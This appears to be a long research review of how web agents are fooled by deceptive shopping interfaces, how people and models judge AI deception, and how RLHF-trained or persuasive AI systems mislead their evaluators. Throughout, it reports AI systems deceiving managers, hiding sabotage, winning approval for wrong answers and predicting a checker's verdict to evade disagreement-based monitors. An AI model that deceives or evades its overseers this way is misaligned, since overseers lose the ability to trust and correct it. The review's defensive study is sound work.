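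The two studies measure different things. Finding the best of about 70 products requires many comparisons, so extra reasoning helps directly, while in many DECEPTICON tasks the outcome depends on a single trick. Still, the newer results make it unsafe to assume that a stronger agent is easier to fool.

In a catalogue of 2,112 products, even GPT-5.6-Sol never found the best one in 50 attempts when the site used the sales techniques, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results. Without the techniques, it found the best product 90% of the time.

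Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five agents, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two checkout tricks. One trick added an unrequested item to the cart, and the other inflated the total by 20%. With only a general warning that websites may be untrustworthy, every agent accepted both tricks whenever it reached them. When explicitly told to check the cart and the total, the agents accepted the extra item 11% to 27% of the time, but still accepted the wrong total 75% to 100% of the time. Neither this study nor CAVEAT tested people on the same pages.

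### Subscriptions and privacy policies

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested six agents and 39 people on altered versions of pages from 19 websites. Some pages had a paid VIP subscription switched on by default. GPT-4o left it on 97.44% of the time, and across the agents the rate ranged from 74% to 100%.

The paper gives the rate for people as 35.90% in its text, which describes them as more cautious than agents, but as 76.92% in its results table. Depending on how far their errors overlap, people and GPT-4o would disagree on 62% to 67% of these pages if the lower figure is right, but on only 21% to 26% if the higher one is. The 56% that Guo and colleagues measured for preselected options lies between the two. Disagreement could therefore expose a fair share of deceptive defaults, though probably not most.

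Other pages showed a privacy policy with malicious instructions visible in its fine print, along with false reasons for collecting unrelated personal data. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 then entered the data. The agents followed the instructions 18% to 74% of the time.

An alarm that compared only whether each reader accepted the policy would rarely go off. If an agent accepted every policy, it would disagree with a person on only one page in 39. Comparing the data they entered would work better, but it would still miss at least 64% of the pages, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a typical participant would both give up the data on them. The participants were using an invented identity and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own details.

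Pages that used emotional language to sell the VIP subscription worked on 69% of people and at most 3% of the time on any agent. Disagreement between a person and an agent would expose most of these pages, as long as the person didn't simply overrule the agent.

| Pattern | Tested by | Worked on people | Worked on agents | Mostly fools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal to subscribe | Chen and colleagues | 69% | 0–3% | People |
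| Popularity and other people's behaviour | Cuvin and colleagues | 18% | 60–94% | Agents |
| Obstacles to the option the user wants | Cuvin and colleagues | 44% | 86–100% | Agents |
| Subscription on by default | Chen and colleagues | 36% or 77% | 74–100% | Agents, or both |
| Preselected option | Guo and colleagues | 56% | 63–87% | Both |
| Trick wording | Guo and colleagues | 53% | 48–66% | Both |
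| Hidden information | Guo and colleagues | 82% | 85–92% | Both |
| Malicious privacy policy | Chen and colleagues | 90% | 18–74% | Both, for most agents |
| Guilt-inducing wording | Guo and colleagues | 15% | 3–17% | Neither |

In SusBench, an alarm based on disagreement would work worst for hidden information. If a person and the GPT-5 agent missed it independently, they would both miss it 75% of the time and disagree 23% of the time. Some tasks fooled every reader, which suggests that their errors overlap more than independent errors would and that they would disagree even less often.

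### People who supervise an agent

Many agents let the user watch and intervene. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of oversight with 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern. They first ran six agents without human oversight. Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

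Some of the agents working alone noticed a deceptive pattern but did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked. A reviewer could have found the problem by reading their reasoning, even though their actions gave no sign of it.

The paper's text reports that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 patterns, but its table shows an improvement for 10, no change for 4 that people already avoided every time, and a decline for 2. The table below gives six of the results, including the larger decline. Each figure is based on about 10 people.

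| Pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 45% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40% | 25% |

Operator was partly responsible for this result. On its own, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns, including the extra item in the cart, and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided the manipulation an average of 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising Operator, so they still went along with it almost half the time even when the agent stopped at the right moment.

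Tang and colleagues also found that participants often skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Skipping protected them from manipulations they hadn't identified, but in practice people who did this would also abandon some harmless purchases.

Supervising the agent introduced new problems. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen and missed dark patterns elsewhere. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and decided they were probably too small. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

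A supervisor who follows an agent's path sees the page as the agent saw it, and is less likely to reach a different answer than someone who reads the page without knowing what the agent did. For an important purchase, people could choose a product themselves before looking at the agent's choice, but they would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Disagreements in ordinary shopping

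People and agents would often choose different products even on an honest website. In CAVEAT, agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without the sales techniques and 17.3% with them. If a person always bought the best product, the two would disagree on 82.7% of the manipulated tasks and 21.4% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. For GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, the disagreement rates would be 46.2% and 9.0%, a ratio of about 5. This stronger agent would disagree with the person less often, but each disagreement would be slightly better evidence of manipulation.

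These ratios would be lower with real shoppers, because they also miss good products and have preferences they never mention. The wording of a request can also affect what an agent buys. When Li and colleagues asked for a product that did well on two features, without giving either priority, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the one that was best on the feature they mentioned first.

The sales techniques in CAVEAT also involve no false statements. In one experiment, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, and its purchases rose from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. If people and the agent disagreed about that product, it would show that the placement had influenced the agent. It would not show that the placement was deceptive, since many websites sell such slots openly.

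### Designers who expect a comparison

A website's operator can measure which version of a page earns more from its human visitors, whereas someone who designs adversarial images has to recruit people to find out which ones fool them. The operator could also run a few popular AI agents on the same versions and keep the designs that work on both people and agents. The table suggests that such a site would rely less on emotional appeals and more on hidden fees and long privacy policies.

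One defence is to compare the final order with the user's request before paying. A program could list every item, recurring charge and piece of personal data, and check that the charges add up to the total. This would catch an extra item or an inflated total even if neither the person nor the agent noticed it. It wouldn't catch a harmful clause in a privacy policy, because accepting the policy adds nothing to the order.

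## People and models judging whether an AI is deceptive or unsafe

People who supervise AI systems often have no definite standard to check against, as a shopper does when comparing a final order with what they asked for. They read a transcript of what an AI wrote or did, and judge whether it lied or whether its plan could hurt someone. Developers also use models for this work, so a person and a model may judge the same transcript. Two studies in 2026 measured how often their verdicts differ when nobody has tampered with the transcript, and which verdict is right when they disagree.

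### Readers who make different mistakes

The argument for using both people and models is that they tend to make mistakes on different items, a property called complementarity. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on 1,200 photographs, each distorted to four degrees. 145 people and five image classifiers sorted the resulting 4,800 images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The researchers then combined the answers two at a time, taking into account how confident each person or classifier was.

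They estimated how closely two readers' leanings towards each category moved together. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers, but only about 0.4 for a person and a classifier. In their model, the combined evidence from two equally good readers has strength

r = (a/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where a/σ measures how well one reader separates the right category from the wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation. A second reader who always leans the same way as the first (ρ = 1) adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.7 the second reader makes the evidence 8% stronger, and at 0.4 about 20% stronger.

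Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a classifier together could do better than two people, even when the classifier was less accurate than the person, but only if their accuracy was fairly similar. They concluded that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, as well as accurate.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) proposed using complementarity for "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people supervise AI systems that may eventually surpass human experts. They tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave its most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority verdict of human raters was right on 80.6%.

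On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Practice may explain part of that further gain, because overall accuracy reached 90.3% in a later round where raters didn't see this evidence.

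### How often people and a model disagree honestly

The gain was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used 1,886 questions. On 306 of them, people and GPT-5-mini judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining their unaided answers in the best way gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. That is about four more right answers on 952 test questions, too few to rule out luck.

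Several of the same researchers published a larger study in October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some are about whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others cover facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge, bias and which of two chatbot replies a user preferred.

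The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each question alone, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. The researchers compared it with the most common of five answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, separately, from Gemini 3 Flash. The leading models are now well ahead of both, so they probably make fewer mistakes and may make different ones.

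The researchers define two quantities:

- Opportunity: the share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- Risk: the share of items on which people are wrong and the model is right.

For unaided people and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. The published accuracies give the other two cells.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
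| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to trust would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet and 62.5% for people.

The same figures imply a limit on how well a disagreement alarm could detect manipulation on this material. On 28.2% of items, either people or Sonnet were right, but not both. An alarm that went off on all of those items and on every manipulated item would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.5. The real limit is probably lower, because people and Sonnet also disagree when they give different wrong answers. If they never gave the same wrong answer, they would disagree on 50.2% of items, and the limit would be about 2.

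The researchers chose difficult material, since combining two readers adds little if either is nearly perfect. They reviewed more than 40 datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. One dataset they rejected tests whether a model can spot backdoors, which are weaknesses deliberately planted in code. The model was right 95.8% of the time. A person who made no mistakes would disagree with it on 4.2% of items, so a disagreement could have a likelihood ratio of up to 24.

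Nobody had altered the transcripts to make people and Sonnet read them differently, although some also show an AI lying or hiding sabotage. The study therefore measures how often disagreement would raise a false alarm about this kind of tampering, but not how often it would catch real tampering.

Honest disagreement varied widely among the three datasets most concerned with deception and safety. All three ask yes/no questions, so people and Sonnet disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracies on the test questions.

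| Question | People right | Sonnet right | They disagree | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this message deceptive? (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 29.5% | 3.4 |
| Is this agent's behaviour suspicious? (SHADE-Arena) | About 61% | 68.9% | About 40% | 2.5 |
| Should a household robot refuse this task? (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 13.6% | 7.4 |

An organisation that wanted to use disagreement as a warning sign would need to measure the disagreement rate for its own task. The overall rate of 28.2% is about twice the rate for the robot tasks and well below the rate for the agent transcripts.

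### Independence also produces false alarms

Complementarity makes it easier to correct mistakes, but it can make disagreement a worse sign of manipulation. If people are right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *a*, and *c* is the covariance of their errors (how much more often they err together than chance predicts), then

share of items on which exactly one is right = *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*) − 2*c*

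If their errors were independent (*c* = 0), exactly one of them would be right on about 46% of items, given the accuracies above. Their errors overlapped, so the actual figure was 28.2%. Readers with the same accuracy but less overlap in their errors would offer more chances to correct a mistake, but would also raise more false alarms.

On the test questions, errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The published accuracies imply that exactly one of the two models was right on 17.9% of these questions, compared with 26.6% for people and Sonnet. An alarm based on disagreement between the two models could therefore reach a likelihood ratio of 5.6, compared with 3.8 for one based on disagreement between people and Sonnet.

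Those limits assume that both alarms catch every attack. Models that make the same mistakes on untouched items may well make the same mistakes when attacked, and then the extra attacks the two-model alarm misses would outnumber the false alarms it avoids. The best pair of readers for detecting manipulation would agree on untouched items and differ on manipulated ones. Identifying such a pair requires testing both readers on manipulated items, not only on untouched ones.

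### Insider-trading reports and household robots

A reviewer can also ask whether a disagreement makes it more likely that the AI in a transcript was deceptive or its task unsafe, which is a separate question from whether someone tampered with the transcript. Two parts of the October study had opposite results on this question.

In one part of Liar's Bench, an AI agent that trades shares receives an insider tip, buys the shares and reports to its manager. People and Sonnet judged whether each report was deceptive. They disagreed about 37 reports, and only 4 of those were deceptive according to the dataset's labels.

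The robot tasks come from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which includes 600 "detailed" tasks that name the objects and actions involved, such as breaking a vase. People and Sonnet disagreed on 66 tasks of this kind, 50 of which were unsafe.

The table splits the disagreements by which side raised the concern, either by calling a report deceptive or by refusing a task. It includes the results for Gemini.

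| Material | Only this side raised a concern | Deceptive or unsafe | Harmless | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | Sonnet | 4 | 31 | 11% |
| Insider-trading reports | People (against Sonnet) | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Insider-trading reports | Gemini | 4 | 21 | 16% |
| Insider-trading reports | People (against Gemini) | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Robot tasks | People (against Sonnet) | 48 | 15 | 76% |
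| Robot tasks | Sonnet | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Robot tasks | People (against Gemini) | 20 | 14 | 59% |
| Robot tasks | Gemini | 8 | 13 | 38% |

When people and Sonnet disagreed about trading reports, Sonnet was almost always more suspicious, and usually wrong. When they disagreed about robot tasks, people were almost always more cautious, and usually right. Always siding with whichever was more suspicious would work fairly well for the robot tasks but badly for the trading reports.

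Gemini's results on the robot tasks show most clearly why it matters which side refused. People and Gemini disagreed on 55 tasks, of which 28 were unsafe and 27 safe, so disagreement alone gave almost no indication of danger. But the task was unsafe in 59% of the cases where only people refused, compared with 38% of those where only Gemini did. An alarm that recorded only that the two answers differed would lose this information.

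The shares in the table also depend on how common deceptive reports and unsafe tasks were overall. Yin and colleagues wrote 300 hazardous and 300 safe detailed tasks, and the October researchers balanced hazardous and safe tasks when they split the questions into training and test sets. With equal numbers of each, 50 disagreements on unsafe tasks and 16 on safe ones give a likelihood ratio of about 3.1.

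In a real home, far fewer than half of all requests would be hazardous. If one request in 1,000 were, a disagreement between people and Sonnet would raise the chance of danger only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. That increase might still justify a pause before the robot turns on a stove, but the disagreement would be a poor reason to suspect the person who made the request.

The October study doesn't report what share of the insider-trading reports were deceptive, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from the 4 in 37. A disagreement would make deception more likely if fewer than 11% of the reports were deceptive, and less likely if more than 11% were, because people and Sonnet would then agree about most of the deceptive reports.

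These comparisons also had few human raters, with only 11 giving unaided judgements on the robot tasks and 31 on Liar's Bench. One unusually cautious rater could therefore have affected many of the robot results.

People and models may notice different kinds of problems. In one set of transcripts in the May study, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to click a link, run code or find a researcher's email address. The cases that people caught but GPT-5-mini missed involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards the email address. The cases that only the model caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources.

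The October researchers gave a model written rules based on the patterns from May and asked it to decide whether people or AI would handle each question better. Averaged across the eight datasets, its choices did no better than always using the AI's answer. The rules did help on Liar's Bench, but a pattern found in one collection of transcripts may not hold in another.

### People who have seen the model's answer

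The comparison with Sonnet also worked less well when people had AI help. The October study tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On the questions that each model got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. People's answers had become more like the model's, and average accuracy alone wouldn't have shown this.

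This weakens an alarm. For example, suppose a set of manipulated items fools Sonnet every time, and people see through them as often as they spotted Sonnet's ordinary mistakes.

| | Alarm goes off on manipulated items | Alarm goes off on untouched items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 36.7% | 28.2% | 1.3 |
| People with Sonnet's help | 20.6% | 17.9% | 1.15 |

Help reduces hits more than it reduces false alarms. Both ratios are low because people rarely noticed Sonnet's mistakes on these difficult questions. An attack that people could easily see through, such as the altered panda, would give a higher ratio.

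The researchers collected the aided and unaided judgements in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. But they found the same pattern with both models, and the way people used the suggestions supports the explanation. When Sonnet's top answer on Liar's Bench was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so much of the persuasion must have come from the reasons it gave.

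In one conversation, an AI chose an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. All three people who judged the second message without help called it deceptive, which matched the label. Sonnet's suggestions included a reason to call it truthful (the AI hadn't been told the user's gender) and a weaker reason to call it deceptive. Two of the three people who read the suggestions called the message truthful.

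The May study found much the same when the model suggested two answers per question. Participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time when the model was wrong. Dividing the question into smaller ones also failed. For a conversation in which a tutor was pushing a malicious link, GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, the supposed topic, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People given this kind of help got all 17 of the deception questions in that test wrong.

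Showing people evidence without a verdict seems safer than including the verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences that were difficult for their fact-checker. Showing its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. When people saw only search results and quotations, they were right 79.3% of the time where the fact-checker was right, up from 71.3% without help. Where it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% without help.

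After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that relies on this kind of help would have to keep testing it. If disagreement is used as an alarm, it is simpler to record the person's own answer before showing any help, so that the help can't influence it. The assistants in these studies were also meant to be useful, and a deceptive one could presumably do more harm.

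### Mistakes the model is sure about

Asking people about every item is expensive, so a common plan is to ask them only when the model's confidence is low. This worked for Jain and colleagues because their fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The plan worked much less well for judgements about deception and safety.

In the May study, GPT-5-mini's confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones on the three deception datasets. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about half the time, as would happen if confidence were assigned at random. None of the study's 39 methods for calculating or adjusting confidence did noticeably better. Adjustment can correct confidence that is too high overall, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original numbers don't.

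The October researchers tested a rule that chose between people and the model by comparing how consistently each side answered. They also tested two versions of the written rules described above. On Liar's Bench, SHADE-Arena and SafeAgentBench, all three methods missed the same cases, about 59% of those in which people could have corrected the model. On the other five datasets, all three missed the same 3% to 4% of such cases.

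On 39 unsafe robot tasks, for example, all three people said that the robot should refuse, and all five of Sonnet's answers said that it should go ahead. Both sides were fully consistent, and the rule settled ties in the model's favour, so it chose Sonnet's answer. Another rule, fitted to earlier results, chose Gemini's answer every time and so missed all 418 chances to correct it with the human answer.

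The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for choosing between the answers in each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever of the two readers was better. Better rules might still recover some of these cases.

The more serious problem for detecting manipulation is that many disagreements would never be discovered. If people see only the items the model is unsure about, an attacker can avoid review by making the model confidently wrong. As with smuggled images, people could catch some of these attacks by checking a random sample of the model's confident answers.

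### Disagreements that expose doubtful labels

Some of the disagreements came from questionable labels. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, people who had seen the model's "suspicious" verdict agreed with it, so their answers were counted as wrong. When the October researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had sent out data without permission, as the model described. They suspect that the label records whether the agent's secret task succeeded, not whether the agent behaved suspiciously.

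The May study, which used transcripts from the same source, confirms that it counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed both its official task and its secret one, and as harmless if it completed only the official one. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed could therefore end up in the harmless group, and a reader who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong.

Other labels depend on how the dataset defines deception. One of the insider-trading reports says that the agent did not act directly on the tip but "considered the possibility" in its decision. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive because it discloses the tip's role. All three unaided people agreed, while Sonnet and Gemini called it deceptive. The models' answer seems defensible, since the agent had bought the shares after repeated tips. If many of the 31 reports that Sonnet wrongly flagged are like this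 one, those errors reflect the dataset's definition of deception more than they show whether people or models are better at detecting lies.

People and Sonnet were each right on less than 47% of the Liar's Bench questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. One possible reason is that many of the lies can't be detected from the text alone. Another is that the labels are based on a different idea of deception from the readers'.

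Missing context can produce the same effect. One question asked which of two replies a user had preferred, and one of the replies ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Sonnet said in its advice that this seemed out of place, and all three people who read the advice chose the other reply. The user had preferred the reply that mentioned the film, quite possibly because the film had come up earlier in the conversation. The study didn't show that earlier part to its raters or models, so they were judging a different text from the one the user had read.

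When a person and a model disagree on a yes/no question, a wrong label changes which of them is counted as right but doesn't affect the disagreement rate. The disagreement rates for the three safety datasets are therefore more reliable than the figures for who was right, including the 4 in 37 and the 50 in 66. Before anyone uses those figures to decide which reader to trust, it would be worth having someone reread the disputed items without seeing the label or either answer.

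## AI systems that persuade the people checking them

An AI system can itself manipulate the person checking it, for example if its training rewarded it for convincing people whether or not it was right. When the manipulation works, that person agrees with the system, so a check that looks for disagreement doesn't detect it.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. Because people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training could make a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing without making it correct more often.

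Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with reliable answer keys. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the researchers tried a specialised reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

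Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs. They earned more for correct judgements. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for answers from after the training, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | Evaluators' errors, before RLHF | After RLHF |
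|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the specialised reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59% to 35%. The evaluators were then wrong more often than right. If about half of the answers were correct, an answer they rejected was more likely to be correct than one they approved.

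Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs than before. But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

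Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that nobody intended.

### Stories cut off before the answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. They found in the code that training cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so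 the main way to earn more reward was to sound convincing.

The researchers repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had ended at about 50%. When the researchers shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

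Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits on information were deliberate, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. The critics replied that the original paper never mentions these limits.

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The cuts affected far fewer of the programming problems (roughly a third), so they probably explain less of the programming result. And the original evaluators did approve more wrong answers. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. Developers can avoid that on questions about short stories, but it will be harder on questions that nobody knows how to check.

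### Explanations written for wrong answers

Even without special training, a model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer when told to. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. The same model wrote all the explanations, in a range of styles, and the researchers discarded the ones that looked least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

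People based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation. In these ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

This comparison probably understates how often people noticed errors. Someone who spots an error is likely to credit their own knowledge, which leaves the unnoticed errors in the explanation group. Across all the ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.4 points lower than right ones, which is still a small gap on a seven-point scale, and in some fields wrong answers scored higher.

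| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Easy questions in all fields | 3.69 | 4.98 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The youngest participants (18 to 24) barely distinguished between the two, with a gap of 0.14 points, compared with 1.07 for those aged 65 and over. The gap was 0.19 for people with the least formal education and between 0.5 and 0.6 for people with degrees.

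Fan and colleagues also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. These participants trusted wrong answers more than others did, but they had the largest gap between their trust in right answers and their trust in wrong ones (1.17 points), so by that measure they were the best at telling the two apart.

The most trusted explanations resembled expert advice, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally earned less trust, so reviewers trained to look for manipulative language would miss the more effective explanations. The study measured trust but not whether participants would have acted on the wrong answers.

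### More claims than anyone can check

An AI system has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation than in a short explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about UK policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 percentage points, and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

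Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would do little to help an organisation whose reviewer had already approved a harmful action.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

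Limiting the length of an AI's explanations might therefore be an easy way to protect reviewers. But these participants were discussing opinions and had no source material to consult. A reviewer who can check a log or document may be harder to persuade.

### A system that predicts what the checker will conclude

A deceptive system may be able to avoid a visible disagreement without persuading anyone. It controls its own report, so if it can predict what the checker will conclude, it can report the same conclusion.

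Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training on feedback can't rule this out. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose that its developers reward correct answers, and that after training the wind gauge jams at zero without their noticing:

1. An honest system infers from the other measurements that it is windy, and says so.
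2. A system that predicts the developers' judgement reports no wind, because that is what they would conclude from the gauge.
3. While the gauge worked, both systems gave the same answers and earned the same reward, so the training had no reason to favour the honest one.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls these two systems the "direct translator" and the "human simulator", names taken from a 2021 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

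In this example, the human simulator agrees with the developers and the honest system doesn't, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would always miss the simulator and lead the developers to investigate the honest system.

According to the theorem, no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training produces a human simulator, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

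An AI system can also mislead the people checking it without planning to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human preferences affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signalled. The user may then take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

### Recording an answer first

If people record their own reading of the evidence before seeing the AI's, its arguments can't influence that reading. An organisation can also measure persuasion by counting how often people abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

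Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. The AI system should therefore have no way to edit the record.

A blind reading, done before seeing the model's argument, also takes time. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment saw the argument from the start, and few people could have read a passage of nearly 4,000 words in three minutes. A blind reading doesn't help against a human simulator either, because a human simulator gives the answer the blind reader would reach anyway. Exposing a human simulator takes a reader who has better evidence or understands the evidence better.

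### A second model that watches

A separate model could read the same evidence, because people often miss the available clues. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which players talk to AI systems and try to detect deception, players were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions. The deceptive AI's replies were consistently shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players didn't use this pattern.

*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of 25 teams playing a trivia game. Each team had three people and an AI assistant that helped them for 10 rounds and then tried to mislead them for 15. *Learning to Lie* (2025), which describes the original games, reports that average scores fell below the level projected from the first 10 rounds, but the fall was statistically significant for only one of the two attack strategies.

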